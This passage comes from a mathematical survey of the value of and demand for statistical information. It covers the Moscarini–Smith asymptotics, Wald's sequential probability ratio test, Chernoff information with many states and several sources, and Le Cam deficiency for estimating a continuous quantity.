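That last step adds a further error, because log(1/p)/C overstates n inside the logarithm. The error shrinks slowly, like log log(1/p) divided by log(1/p). For Gaussian readings it raises demand relative to the formula, so the difference is slightly more than one at some arbitrarily low prices. The theorem should therefore say "within any number larger than one" instead of "within one".

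### How low the price must be

For Gaussian readings, an even prior and the simple bet, C is 0.125 and c·(1 − ρ) is 0.0938. The table compares the number of signals the formula gives with the number that maximises V(n) − p·n.

| Price per reading | log(1/p)/C | Corrected formula | Exact demand | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36.8 | 3.5 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 55.3 | 20.3 | 24 | 0.024 |
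| 0.0001 | 73.7 | 37.5 | 40 | 0.004 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 110.5 | 72.8 | 75 | 0.000075 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 184.2 | 144.4 | 146 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

If a correct bet is worth a million dollars, a price of 0.0001 means $100 per reading. At that price, the first-order term is nearly twice the true demand, and the corrected formula is two and a half readings too low. At a price of 10⁻¹⁰, or a hundredth of a cent per reading, the first-order term is still 26% too high and the corrected formula is 1.6 readings too low. The first-order term comes within 10% of true demand only below a price of about 10⁻²⁵, so it describes the shape of the demand curve but is no use for choosing a sample size.

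An easy repair is to put the formula's own answer into the inner logarithm in place of log(1/p)/C and calculate again. This gives 40.2 signals at a price of 0.0001 and 145.4 at 10⁻¹⁰.

### What logarithmic demand implies

Halving the price or doubling the stakes adds only about log 2/C signals to a large order, which is 5.5 readings in the Gaussian example. At a price of 0.0001 the price elasticity is about −0.18, so a 10% price cut raises demand by less than 2%. The elasticity is about −0.05 at a price of 10⁻¹⁰, and it goes to zero as the price does. Moscarini and Smith point out that demand here therefore can't have constant elasticity, although it does when someone estimates a continuous quantity.

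As the price p goes to zero, buyers buy more and more signals, but their total spending, about p·log(1/p)/C, also goes to zero. A seller who charges this buyer the same price for every reading earns the most by charging 0.191 and selling her one.

Changing the prior or the payoffs changes a large order by only a fixed number of signals. Once the price is low enough, a buyer who starts 99% sure of L orders about 13 fewer readings than an undecided buyer, and this gap stays about the same as the price falls further. At a price of 0.0001 per reading, the buyer who is 99% sure orders 26.

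Better signals have a larger C, so at low prices people buy fewer of them. At a price of 0.0001, an undecided buyer orders 40 readings, or 167 balls if the urn is her only source. That is 4.2 balls for each reading, and as the price falls the ratio slowly approaches 6.1, the number of balls worth one reading by Chernoff's measure. Theorem 3, like Theorem 2, excludes the urn, but the first-order term still applies.

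At high prices the comparison reverses. At a price of 0.02 she orders six readings or three balls, while at 0.01 she orders nine readings or eleven balls. A seller who improves a signal may therefore sell more or fewer units at the same price.

### Wald's sequential test

The buyer of 40 readings pays for all of them even if the first ten leave almost no doubt. If she can see each result before she pays for the next, she can keep buying only until the evidence is clear.

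Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, analysed a rule of this kind, the *sequential probability ratio test*. After each signal she adds its log-likelihood ratio to a running total. She stops and chooses B if the total reaches an upper limit, or A if it falls to a lower limit, and otherwise draws another signal. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error chances at least as small needs fewer signals on average in either state, L or H.

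The best policy for a Bayesian buyer who pays a constant price per signal depends only on her current belief, because she can't recover what she has already spent and a given belief always leaves her with the same prospects. She should stop when she is close to certain, because even learning the state for sure would then be worth less than the price of one signal.

To find when she should stop buying signals, suppose she chooses B when her log-odds reach a limit b, and consider raising b by a small amount d.

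- In state H her log-odds rise by D(H‖L) per signal on average, so she needs about d/D(H‖L) more signals, at a cost of p·d/D(H‖L).
- When she stops at b, the probability she still gives to L is about exp(−b). The higher limit reduces it by a fraction d, which saves her m(L)·exp(−b)·d in expected mistakes.

At the best limit the two amounts are equal, so when she stops, her chance of being wrong is about

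exp(−b) = p / [m(L)·D(H‖L)].

For Gaussian readings and the simple bet this is 2p. At a price of 0.0001 she stops when she is about 99.98% sure.

The rest follows from an identity due to Wald, that the expected total of the log-likelihood ratios equals the expected number of signals times the mean of each. In state H the total must climb from zero to b, minus the prior log-odds. Since b is log(1/p) plus a constant, the expected number of signals is

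E[n | H] ≈ log(1/p) / D(H‖L),

and in state L the same argument gives log(1/p)/D(L‖H). The calculation ignores the small amount by which the last signal carries the total past the limit, which does not grow as the price falls.

Chernoff proved results of this kind in *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959). In his survey *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (1973), he pointed out that log p is "dimensionally wrong" unless one divides the price by the cost of a mistake, as the formula for exp(−b) does.

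### Why the Chernoff information drops out

The size of a batch depends on how fast near-ties become rare as signals accumulate, which Chernoff information measures. A sequential buyer who reaches a near-tie buys more signals. Near-ties are rare when signals are cheap, so her expected number of signals depends mainly on how fast beliefs typically converge.

For Gaussian readings, D is four times C, so as the price of a signal approaches zero, the average number she buys one at a time approaches a quarter of the number she would order in one batch. For the machine alarm, the fraction is about 18% if the machine is faulty and 36% if it is working.

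The next table compares the exact batch with the best sequential policy, for an even prior and the simple bet. The sequential buyer watches a Brownian path instead of separate Gaussian readings, which avoids overshooting the limits. The buyer pays at a rate of p per stretch of path that carries as much information as one reading.

| Price per reading | Batch size | Chance of a wrong bet | Expected number, one at a time | Chance of a wrong bet |
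|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.067 | 7.2 | 0.023 |
| 0.001 | 24 | 0.0072 | 12.3 | 0.0020 |
| 0.0001 | 40 | 0.00078 | 17.0 | 0.00020 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 75 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 26.2 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 146 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 44.7 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

At every price, the sequential buyer uses fewer readings on average than the batch buyer and also makes fewer mistakes. At a price of 0.0001 per reading, her expected loss, counting both mistakes and readings, is 0.0019, against 0.0048 for the batch. Chernoff noted that for small p most of this loss is the cost of sampling, and here sampling accounts for about nine tenths of it. Her number of readings varies widely, and about one time in fifty she needs more than the 40 she would have ordered in a batch.

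The saving is also well below three quarters at ordinary prices. When a signal costs 0.0001, she buys 43% as many signals as in the batch, and even at 10⁻¹⁰ she buys 31% as many.

Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, study the same Brownian problem but hold the chance of error fixed. They prove that the expected length of Wald's test, as a fraction of the fixed sample with the same error chance, lies between 1/4 and 2/π (about 0.64) and falls steadily as the permitted error falls. The fraction is 0.49 for a 5% error chance and 0.36 for 0.1%. It reaches 0.30 only at an error chance of about 2 in 10 million, and 0.26 at about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. For error chances between 5% and 0.1%, a planner can expect to save between half and two thirds of the sample.

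Those figures assume the same permitted chance of error in both states. Doerks and colleagues show that if the two chances differ greatly, the expected number of signals in the less favourable state can be almost as large as the fixed sample size, even when both chances are tiny.

The urn gives a similar result. At a price of 0.0001 per ball and with an even prior, the best rule when buying one ball at a time is to stop when one colour leads by 16. This takes 80 balls on average, compared with 167 in the best single batch.

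A buyer who buys one signal at a time can also switch sources as the evidence changes, which a single batch doesn't allow. Chernoff's 1959 method chooses, at each step, the experiment with the largest divergence between the hypothesis that currently looks true and its closest rival. If a day of the alarm costs as much as a ball, and both sources are available for the same pair of states, the buyer should watch the alarm while the evidence favors a fault (a divergence of 0.144 per day against 0.081 per ball) and draw balls while it favors a working machine (0.081 per ball against 0.071 per day). Chernoff admitted that his method was coarse for moderate samples, because it relies as heavily on an early guess from a few observations as on a later one.

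### Demand without a sudden drop

At a prior of 0.2, a batch buyer's demand for Gaussian readings drops from three to none when the price passes 0.0223. A buyer with the same prior who watches the Brownian path and can stop at any time has no such sudden drop. She buys the equivalent of about 3.35 readings on average at a price of 0.0223 and about one at 0.05. Her demand falls smoothly to zero at 0.077, more than three times the price at which the batch buyer stops buying.

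This is because she no longer commits to the later readings when she pays for the first. If the early evidence confirms her prior, she stops after spending very little, and if it goes against her prior, she is near the threshold, where further evidence is worth most. Moscarini and Smith's working paper *Wald Revisited* (1998) argued that this setting, in which the buyer can always buy more signals, is the one that produces a sensible law of demand for information.

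### An impatient experimenter

Wald's buyer doesn't care how long she takes, but the decision maker in Moscarini and Smith's *The Optimal Level of Experimentation* (2001) discounts future payoffs at an interest rate r. At every moment she chooses how many signals n to run per unit of time, at a cost K(n). K is strictly convex, so each extra signal at the same moment costs more than the last. Moscarini and Smith justify this by noting that a larger effort must draw on less capable researchers, and that laboratories working at the same time often duplicate each other's results.

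Let W be the value of her whole plan at her current belief. The information she gains per unit of time is proportional to n, so each unit of intensity brings the same benefit, and she raises n until the marginal cost K′(n) equals that benefit. Her total benefit per unit of time is then n·K′(n), and her net gain is n·K′(n) − K(n). While she continues, this gain must just cover what she loses by postponing the final payoff, which is r·W. So

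n·K′(n) − K(n) = r·W.

Because K is strictly convex, the left side increases with n, so the intensity is higher when the value W is higher. For example, if K(n) = n², then n = √(r·W).

In the simple bet, W is lowest at even odds, so she experiments least when she is most unsure. She speeds up as she grows more confident of either state, and works fastest just before she stops. This is surprising because, as Moscarini and Smith confirm, the option to experiment is worth most at the threshold belief. But she discounts future costs, so she prefers to put off the expensive, intensive work until she is close to stopping.

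When the choice is between building a new product and abandoning it for a payoff of zero, W rises with the probability that the product works, so research speeds up after good news and slows down after bad news. Moscarini and Smith mention that clinical trials of new drugs proceed in three phases of growing size, which fits the model, though they concede that worries about side effects may matter more in that case. Regulators also require the phases, so the trials are weak evidence for the model. Moscarini and Smith prove that spending on experiments rises over time on average for a broad class of cost functions, including n raised to any power above one.

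Greater impatience has two opposite effects on intensity. A higher r lowers W, since the final payoff is worth less today, but it often lowers W by a smaller proportion than r has risen. The product r·W then increases and she experiments faster. In the build-or-abandon case, a more impatient experimenter works less intensively at low beliefs and more intensively at high ones. She also stops sooner, so the range of beliefs at which she experiments narrows. (The printed proposition has the range widening, but the authors' explanation and the argument in their appendix both imply the opposite.)

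The result depends on the final payoff being a lump sum. If the decision instead yields income forever, a higher interest rate also lowers the value of that income, and she experiments less at every belief.

### When one batch is still best

If an idle laboratory costs nothing, the intensity goes to zero as r does, and she samples one signal at a time, as in Wald's problem. As K approaches a straight line, the intensity grows without limit at every belief where she experiments. Moscarini and Smith describe this limit as one massive experiment at the start. In their 2002 paper they use it to defend the assumption of a single batch, writing that one-shot sampling is still optimal with discounting and a constant cost per signal.

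But in the 2001 model she sees the evidence as it accumulates, no matter how fast she runs the experiment. Even at very high speed she can stop when her belief reaches a limit, so if the price per signal is constant, she gets Wald's saving with almost no delay. Ordering a fixed number in advance is better only if results come back too slowly for her to react to them, or if each separate order has its own cost.

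*Asymptotically Optimal Multistage Hypothesis Tests*, a Caltech thesis, notes that optimality proofs for sequential tests assume that cost is proportional to the average number of observations, but n experiments with one observation each often cost much more than one experiment with n observations.

In the Gaussian example, even a small cost per order makes a single batch the better choice. At a price of 0.0001 per reading, the sequential buyer places about 17 orders instead of one and gains 0.0029 in total. If each extra order costs her more than about 0.00018, roughly the price of two readings, she does better with a single batch of 40. Delay alone can reduce her payoff by that much. At an interest rate of 5% a year, waiting one day reduces the value of a payoff of 1 by 0.00014, so the single batch is better if each result takes two days to arrive.

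She can also buy signals in a few groups. Chernoff thought that double sampling, in which the first sample determines the size of the second, was probably of more practical interest than all the rest of sequential experimentation. He describes a procedure by Jack Kiefer and Jerome Sacks in which she takes a first sample much smaller than log(1/p), guesses the state from it, and uses that guess to choose the size of the second sample. As the price goes to zero, this does as well to first order as deciding after every signal.

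## More than two states and several sources of signals, 1981 to 2022

With more than two states, each pair has its own Chernoff index, which depends only on how the signal is distributed in those two states. The chance of confusing the two falls roughly like that index to the power n, where n is the number of signals. The pair that is hardest to tell apart has the largest index, and after enough signals nearly all mistakes are confusions between those two states.

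### Torgersen's rate

Torgersen (1981), in *Measures of Information Based on Comparison with Total Information*, asked how far n signals fall short of an experiment that reveals the state itself. He measured the shortfall by Le Cam's *deficiency*, the most that any decision maker with bounded payoffs can lose by having one experiment instead of another. Helgeland (1982), in *Additional Observations and Statistical Information in the Case of 1-Parameter Exponential Distributions*, gives the result for finitely many states: the n-th root of the deficiency converges to the largest pairwise Chernoff index. Because the deficiency covers every prior and every bounded payoff, this rate holds even for the decision maker who loses most from having only n signals.

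Igor Vajda had come close to this result fourteen years earlier. In *On the Statistical Decision Problems with Finite Parameter Space* (1967), he proved that the expected loss lies between two fixed multiples of the overlap between the two most similar distributions of n signals. Chernoff's theorem gives the rate at which that overlap shrinks, and therefore the exact rate for the loss, but Vajda concluded only that the loss falls exponentially.

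He also showed that the result requires a finite number of states. His example has infinitely many, and in state i the signal is uniformly distributed between 2⁻ⁱ − 1 and 2⁻ⁱ. The chance of confusing any two given states falls exponentially, but because some pairs of states have arbitrarily close signal distributions, the overall chance of a mistake falls more slowly than any exponential.

Torgersen's rate is too crude to determine what one more signal is worth. Moscarini and Smith point out that his proof for many states works only for simple bets, in which naming the true state pays 1 and anything else pays 0.

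### Moscarini and Smith's Theorem 4

Moscarini and Smith removed both limits. They assume that each state has its own best action and that one pair of states has a strictly larger index than every other pair. Call these states 1 and 2, with prior probabilities q₁ and q₂, and let gap₁₂(n) be the full-information gap for someone who already knows that the state is 1 or 2. Then

gap(n) = (q₁ + q₂) · gap₁₂(n) · (1 + O(rⁿ)),

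where r is a number below 1. The problem with many states shrinks to the two-state problem, and the error in treating it that way vanishes exponentially.

To see that the gap is at least this large, suppose the decision maker gets a free extra signal before she samples. If the state is 1 or 2, the signal reveals only that it is one of those two. Otherwise it reveals the state exactly. The extra signal can't lower her expected payoff, so it can't widen her gap. With it, she loses nothing in the other states and faces the two-state problem with probability q₁ + q₂, so her gap is exactly (q₁ + q₂)·gap₁₂(n).

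The gap is hardly any larger, because a simple rule does almost as well. Suppose that if state 1 or 2 is the most probable after n signals, she takes the action that would be best if only those two states were possible. Otherwise, she takes the best action for the most probable state. Her losses from confusing 1 and 2 are then at most (q₁ + q₂)·gap₁₂(n). Any other loss requires a false state to look more probable than the true one, in a pair other than states 1 and 2. By Chernoff's bound, the chance of this is at most the sum of the other pairs' indices, each raised to the power n. These indices are all smaller than the index of states 1 and 2, so these losses vanish faster than gap₁₂(n).

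Moscarini and Smith's proof of this upper bound is more complicated. They bound the chance of each wrong action in each state, separating the evidence for the hardest rival state from the evidence for all the others. The printed proof omits a small margin that it needs, and it counts some losses twice when there are more than two actions. The theorem is still correct, as the simpler rule shows.

The two-state gap has the form c·ρⁿ/√n, so the gap with many states does too. The results on marginal value and demand use only this form, so they hold there as well, with ρ now the index of the pair of states that is hardest to tell apart.

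As with two states, extra actions change the constant c but not the rate. With many states, an action affects c only if it is the best choice at some belief divided between states 1 and 2. An action that hedges between two other states reduces her losses in small samples, but even without it those losses would vanish faster than the losses from confusing states 1 and 2.

### Three states on a line

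Suppose the Gaussian reading has variance 1 and mean 0, 1 or 3, depending on the state. As Datta and colleagues note, the Chernoff information between two such distributions is the squared difference in means divided by 8. It is 1/8 for means 0 and 1, 1/2 for 1 and 3, and 9/8 for 0 and 3.

In the simple bet with an even prior, she bets on 0 if the average reading is below 1/2, on 3 if it is above 2, and on 1 otherwise. Her chance of a wrong bet is (2/3)·[Φ(−√n/2) + Φ(−√n)]. The first term comes from averages on the wrong side of 1/2 and the second from averages on the wrong side of 2. Theorem 4 includes only the first term.

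| Readings n | Chance of a wrong bet, means 0, 1, 3 | Share from the boundary at 2 | Chance of a wrong bet, means 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.311 | 34% | 0.411 |
| 4 | 0.121 | 13% | 0.212 |
| 9 | 0.0454 | 2% | 0.0891 |
| 16 | 0.0152 | 0.1% | 0.0303 |
| 25 | 0.0041 | 0.005% | 0.0083 |

After 16 readings, the state with mean 3 matters only because it is so easy to recognise. It is the true state a third of the time, so she needs 19 readings to bring the chance of a wrong bet below 1%, compared with 22 if only the means 0 and 1 are possible.

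The pair of states that is hardest to tell apart eventually determines how fast she learns, even if one of the two is very unlikely, but this can take a while. Suppose she gives a mean of 0 a prior probability of one in a million and divides the rest equally between means of 1 and 3. Most of her expected loss comes from confusing 1 with 3 for the first 23 readings, and from confusing 0 with 1 after that.

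### When two pairs tie

If the means are 0, 1 and 2, the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 2) both have Chernoff information 1/8, so there is no unique hardest pair and Theorem 4 does not apply. The exact chance of a wrong bet is (4/3)·Φ(−√n/2), the sum of the two pairs' separate contributions. The gap still has the form c·ρⁿ/√n, but c is 1.064, compared with 0.798 for two states. The marginal value still falls at Chernoff's rate.

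Ties for the hardest pair of states never change the exponential rate. For simple bets, *Information from coincidences* (2026) has a short proof that bounds the chance of a mistake above by the sum over all pairs and below by the hardest pair alone. The number of pairs doesn't grow with n, so the two bounds have the same exponent. According to *The Social Learning Barrier* (2025), always betting on the most probable state achieves this rate. For general payoffs, Baker shows that the gap stays between two constant multiples of ρⁿ/√n.

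Bounds of this kind are too loose to determine the marginal value. But the constant c also carries over to more than two states, provided that each tied pair satisfies the conditions of the two-state theorem. Suppose she always takes the action that would be best if only the two most probable states were possible. Her gap is then at most the sum of the gaps for the separate pairs, plus her losses when the sample makes at least two other states more probable than the true one. Such samples are exponentially rarer than near-ties within the hardest pair.

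The Hellinger transform extends to three densities as the integral of the product of the densities raised to powers that add up to 1. Its minimum is the index for a three-way near-tie, and minus the logarithm of that minimum is the *multivariate Chernoff information*. Setting one power to zero gives the Hellinger transform of the remaining pair, so the three-way minimum can't be higher than any pairwise minimum. Because the transform is convex, the three-way minimum is strictly lower than the largest pairwise one. For example, if each signal is a pair of Gaussian readings and the three states' means form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, each pair of states has Chernoff information 1/8 and all three together have 1/6.

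Exact ties are rare in naturally occurring signals, but near-ties have almost the same effect in samples of ordinary size. With means 0, 1 and 2.1, Theorem 4 applies, and confusing 0 with 1 should eventually account for almost all mistakes. But about a third of the mistakes after 25 readings, and about 6% after 100, still come from confusing 1 with 2.1. Adding up the gaps of all the pairs takes little more work and gives a much better approximation.

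### When one action is best in several states

Theorem 4 also assumes that every state has its own best action. If a doctor would prescribe the same drug for two diseases, she doesn't need to tell them apart. But she can't merge the two diseases into one state, because the signals would no longer be independent given the merged state.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems*, found how fast the gap shrinks in every problem with finitely many states and actions. They call a set of states *incompatible* if no single action is best in all of them. The gap falls exponentially at a rate equal to the smallest multivariate Chernoff information of any incompatible set. As with two states, neither the prior nor the size of the losses affects the rate. If a sample leaves several states plausible but one action is best in all of them, the decision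 maker can take that action and lose nothing, so the gap comes only from samples that leave all the states in an incompatible set about equally plausible.

With means 0, 1 and 3, suppose one action is best for both 0 and 1 and another is best for 3. Confusing 0 with 1 then no longer leads to the wrong action. Among pairs with different best actions, 1 and 3 are the hardest to tell apart, so the rate rises from 1/8 to 1/2.

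The change is larger if she only has to name a state that is *not* the true one. Any two of the three states are then compatible, since she can safely name the third. Only the set of all three is incompatible, and its multivariate Chernoff information is 9/8. She can ignore 1, naming 3 if the average reading is below 1.5 and 0 if it is above.

With three states, naming one to exclude is the same as shortlisting the other two. For shortlists of m states, the rate is the smallest multivariate Chernoff information over all sets of m + 1 states. Park and Lee believe they are the first to give an exact rate for this problem. But Torgersen had already used Hellinger transforms to express the rate for confidence sets with a fixed number of points, which are shortlists. He studied the worst-case chance of leaving out the true state, which falls at the same rate as the average chance when there are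 finitely many states.

Park and Lee's proof gives upper and lower bounds on the gap that differ by a constant factor, so, like Torgersen's, it does not determine the marginal value of a signal.

### Buying from several sources

In Baker's model, a buyer with a fixed budget can order signals from several sources at different prices, but must order them all before she sees any results. He calls a source's Chernoff information for a pair of states its *precision* for that pair. To allow fractional amounts, he lets the buyer choose the expected number of signals and makes the actual number random. This lowers the precision of a Gaussian reading from 0.125 to 0.118, because a random sample size is worse than a fixed one with the same average. Most of his results also hold for whole numbers of signals.

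With two states, one source is enough if all signals are ordered in advance. The Hellinger transform of a mixed sample is the product of the transforms of its parts, and a single t has to minimise the whole product. If the sources have their minima at different values of t, the precision of the mixture is less than the sum of the precisions of its parts. The minimum is at 0.5 for the urn and 0.41 for the machine alarm. One ball has a precision of 0.0204 and one day of the alarm has 0.0256, but together they have 0.0456 instead of 0.0460. The precision per dollar of a mixture can therefore never exceed that of its best component. If a ball and a day cost the same, two days of the alarm, with a precision of 0.0511, are better than one of each. As the budget grows, the share of any second source in the best order shrinks to zero.

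With three states, mixing can help a great deal, because one source can cover another's weakness. Suppose the states are X, Y and Z. A scale gives readings with mean 0 in X, 2 in Y and 3 in Z, and a thermometer gives readings with mean 0, 1 and 3. Both have independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Their precisions are:

| Pair of states | Scale | Thermometer | One reading of each |
|---|---|---|---|
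| X and Y | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Y and Z | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| X and Z | 1.125 | 1.125 | 2.25 |

Two readings from the scale have a precision of 0.25 for the pair of states they distinguish worst, Y and Z, while one reading from each instrument has 0.625. With an even prior and ten readings, she bets on the wrong state 3.8% of the time with the scale alone and 0.8% of the time with five readings from each instrument.

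Baker proves that this method works in general when signals are cheap. The best bundle is approximately the one that maximises precision for its worst pair of states, and the percentage error shrinks in proportion to the prices. A buyer who cares only about her expected payoff therefore acts as if she cared only about the most likely mistake. Since precision does not depend on the prior or the payoffs, buyers who face the same prices choose nearly the same proportions of signals whenever the best bundle is unique. Those proportions also stay about the same as the budget grows.

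### Kinks and jumps

An *indifference curve* connects all the bundles that are worth the same to the buyer. In the textbook case it is smooth and bends inwards, so when one good becomes slightly more expensive, she shifts a little towards the other. Baker's curves have a different shape. For a single pair of states, the bundles with a given precision form a curve that bows outwards, or a straight line in the Gaussian example. The worst pair determines a bundle's value, so the buyer's indifference curve follows whichever of these curves lies furthest out, with an inward-pointing kink wherever the worst pair changes.

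For the scale and the thermometer, the kink is at equal numbers of readings. If a scale reading costs between a quarter and four times as much as a thermometer reading, she buys the same number of each. If it costs more than that, she stops using the scale. Small price changes therefore have almost no effect on the proportions, except at a few critical prices, where the proportions jump.

A source can be worth buying even if another is better for every pair of states. If the better source is expensive and weak on a particular pair, adding signals from a cheaper source that does relatively well on that pair can cost less than buying more signals from the better one.

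Baker also finds that, in general, the buyer uses at most as many sources in non-vanishing proportions as there are pairs of states, so the limit is one source for two states, three for three states and six for four. If she used more sources than there were pairs tied for worst, she could change the proportions without spending more, in a direction that left the precision of every tied pair unchanged to first order. Because the curves bow outwards, a small move in that direction would raise the precision of all the tied pairs, so the original bundle couldn't have been the best.

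At a kink, at least two pairs of states are tied as the hardest to distinguish. Moscarini and Smith could reasonably treat such ties as exceptional for a single given signal, but a buyer who combines sources well will often create them. Away from the kinks, one pair is the hardest, and the rate at which one source replaces another is the ratio of their precisions for that pair. With only two states and a large mixed sample of Gaussian readings and balls, a reading is worth 6.12 balls, so it takes seven balls to make up for losing one reading.

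### How good the approximation is

Baker tested the rule numerically on an example with three states and two sources. The approximation counts only the most likely mistake, which causes little error when the other mistakes are much rarer. Near a kink in the approximate indifference curves, though, two kinds of mistake are almost equally likely, and the true curves bend smoothly there.

The rule usually recommends a bundle at a kink, where the approximation is less accurate. But the approximation is very accurate away from the kinks, so the true best bundle can't be far from a kink. In Baker's simulations, the distance between the recommended and true best bundles stays roughly constant as the budget grows and becomes negligible as a percentage. He also calculated how the buyer's purchases respond to the price of one source when her budget is adjusted to keep her expected loss the same. The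 rule predicts flat steps, and the true demand curve follows them closely except near the jumps, which it rounds off.

With small budgets, the rule often gets the amounts wrong but usually still picks the right sources. Baker concludes that the rule works best with few states, because many states create many kinks close together, which may make the true curve look smooth at realistic sample sizes. If the unknown is continuous, there is no worst pair, since any two states have others closer together between them, and Baker uses a different method for that case.

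## When the unknown is a continuous quantity, 1974 to 2024

A decision maker often wants to know how large an effect is, not only whether there is one. The state can then take any value in some range, so there is no pair of states that is hardest to tell apart and fixes an exponential rate. The remaining loss usually shrinks like a power of n, which is far slower than exponentially.

### Estimating a normal mean

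Suppose the state is a number θ with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1. Each signal equals θ plus independent normal noise of variance 1. The decision maker estimates θ, and the loss is the squared error.

Each reading adds 1 to the reciprocal of the variance of her belief, which starts at 1. After n readings the variance is therefore 1/(n+1), whatever the readings were. Her best answer is the mean of her belief, and her expected loss is its variance, so

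gap(n) = 1/(n+1) and V(n+1) − V(n) = 1/((n+1)(n+2)).

The first reading is worth 1/2 and the second 1/6, so returns fall from the start, but slowly. The 101st reading is worth 0.000097, compared with 0.000000035 in the two-state example with means 0 and 1 and an even prior.

If each reading costs p, she keeps buying while the next one is worth at least p, so she buys about 1/√p readings. That is 99 readings at a price of 0.0001 and about 100,000 at 10⁻¹⁰. Halving the price raises a large order by 41%. If the unknown had only two possible states, it would add only five or six readings.

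She also gains nothing by buying one reading at a time. The values of the readings change her answer but not how uncertain she is, so she has no reason to stop earlier or later than planned, and the saving from Wald's sequential test disappears.

### Ever closer alternatives

Two means a distance δ apart have Chernoff information δ²/8, so for any fixed δ the chance of confusing them falls exponentially with the number of readings, n. But if δ is 1/√n, someone choosing between them after n readings is wrong 31% of the time, however large n is. Values about 1/√n apart therefore remain hard to distinguish, and an error of that size causes a loss of about 1/n.

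Suppose instead that θ must be a multiple of 0.1, with prior probabilities that follow the same bell curve. The exponential law now applies, but its effect appears only after many readings. After 400 readings the expected loss is still almost exactly 1/401. After 1,000 it is 0.00084, compared with 0.00100 for a continuous θ. After 10,000 it is below 6 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 0.0001.

Even with only two actions, her chance of error falls more slowly than exponentially. If she bets on whether the continuous θ is positive, her chance of being wrong is arctan(1/√n)/π, which is 0.25 after one reading, 0.032 after 100, and about 1/(π√n) in large samples. Most of her mistakes happen when θ is close to zero. If she knew that θ was at least 1/2 away from zero, the chance would be at most Φ(−√n/2) and would fall exponentially, although θ could still take infinitely many values. This is because the states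 that call for different bets would be at least 1 apart.

| Problem | Gap in large samples | Demand at p = 0.0001 | Demand at p = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean is 0 or 1, simple bet, even prior | 0.80·ρⁿ/√n | 40 | 146 |
| Any mean, squared error | 1/n | 99 | about 100,000 |
| Any mean, bet on its sign | 0.32/√n | 136 | about 1.4 million |

### The most that one more observation can be worth

The rate depends on the decision problem, as the last two rows show. Le Cam's *deficiency* of one experiment relative to another is the most that anyone can lose by having the first instead of the second, over all priors and all payoffs between 0 and 1, so using it doesn't require choosing a problem.

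The deficiency also measures how well someone who sees only the first experiment, and doesn't know the state, can imitate the second. In each state, the imitation's error is the largest difference between the probabilities that it and the second experiment give to the same event. The deficiency is the largest error over all states, for the best possible imitation. If it is zero, the second experiment is a garbling of the first, which is the case Blackwell's theorem covers.

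Axelrod, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *On the Statistical Complexity of Sample Amplification*, describe the same quantity using a game. One player has n observations and tries to pass off a larger set as genuine. The other knows the true distribution and tries to detect the fake.

For normal readings, the average contains all the evidence about θ. The average of n readings is the best available imitation of the average of n + 1, but its distribution is slightly too wide. The resulting deficiency, which is the most that one more reading can add to the expected payoff when payoffs run from 0 to 1, is about 0.242/n. (Helgeland, who credits the formula to Torgersen, gives 0.48/n for payoffs from −1 to 1.) The gain comes arbitrarily close to this maximum when the decision maker has a very spread-out prior and wins 1 if an interval of length 2/√n that she names contains θ. With n readings she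 wins about 68% of the time, and one more reading raises that probability by about 0.242/n.

The bound in Le Cam (1974), *On the Information Contained in Additional Observations*, implies that when the state has finitely many dimensions, one more observation is worth at most a constant times 1/√n. Helgeland then showed that the true order is 1/n for one-parameter exponential families (which include the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions) when the parameter lies in a bounded interval. In large samples, one more observation is worth between 0.242/n and 0.484/n.

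The upper bound comes from showing how a decision maker with n signals can imitate a sample of n + 1. If the signals are draws from an urn whose share of green balls is unknown, she picks one of her n draws at random and counts it twice. Helgeland's calculation implies that the result differs from a real sample of n + 1 balls by at most 1/(n+1). With other signals, she estimates their distribution from her sample, draws a fake signal from the estimate and inserts it at a random place in the sequence. The place must be random because her estimate is off by about 1/√n, and an inspector who knew which signal was fake could use an error of that size to tell the imitation from a real sample. When the fake could be any of the n + 1 signals, the chance variation among the genuine ones hides most of the error, and the difference shrinks to order 1/n.

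Mammen (1986), in *The Statistical Information Contained in Additional Observations*, found that adding r observations to a sample of n is worth an amount of order r/n, under general conditions on the dimension of the state. The gain therefore depends on the proportional increase in sample size. Doubling a sample of normal readings is worth up to 0.166, whether it grows from 10 to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. Mammen describes this as information growing logarithmically.

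Each observation is worth more when there are more unknowns. When each observation contains one reading for each of 100 unknown means, one more observation is worth up to about 2.8/n, nearly twelve times as much as with one mean. Axelrod and colleagues find the same pattern for many families of distributions: with d unknown quantities, n observations can pass for n plus a number on the order of n/√d. If the inspector's advantage can be at most 0.1, 100 readings of a single mean can pass for about 150, but 100 lists of 100 readings can pass for only about 103.

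### Does the slow rate come from the worst case?

Moscarini and Smith contrast Mammen's 1/n rate with their own exponential rate. They describe the deficiency as a worst-case analysis across priors and payoffs, and say that their gaps vanish exponentially because the decision maker's prior and payoffs stay fixed as the sample grows. This can't be the main reason, because with finitely many states the worst-case gap also falls exponentially.

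For two states, the chance of naming the wrong one after n signals is the integral, over all possible samples, of the smaller of (1 − q)·f(x|L) and q·f(x|H), where f is now the density of the whole sample. The smaller of two positive numbers a and b is never more than aᵗ·b¹⁻ᵗ for any t between 0 and 1. Hence, at the best t,

chance of error ≤ (1 − q)^τ · q^(1−τ) · ρⁿ ≤ ρⁿ.

This holds for every prior q. If she takes the best action for the state she considers more probable, she loses at most 1 when she is wrong, so the gap is also at most ρⁿ for all payoffs between 0 and 1. One more signal can't be worth more than the gap. With more states, the same bound holds after adding up over all pairs of states.

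Moscarini and Smith's explanation of Mammen's result is surprising because they cite Torgersen's exponential rate for finitely many states, which is itself a worst-case rate.

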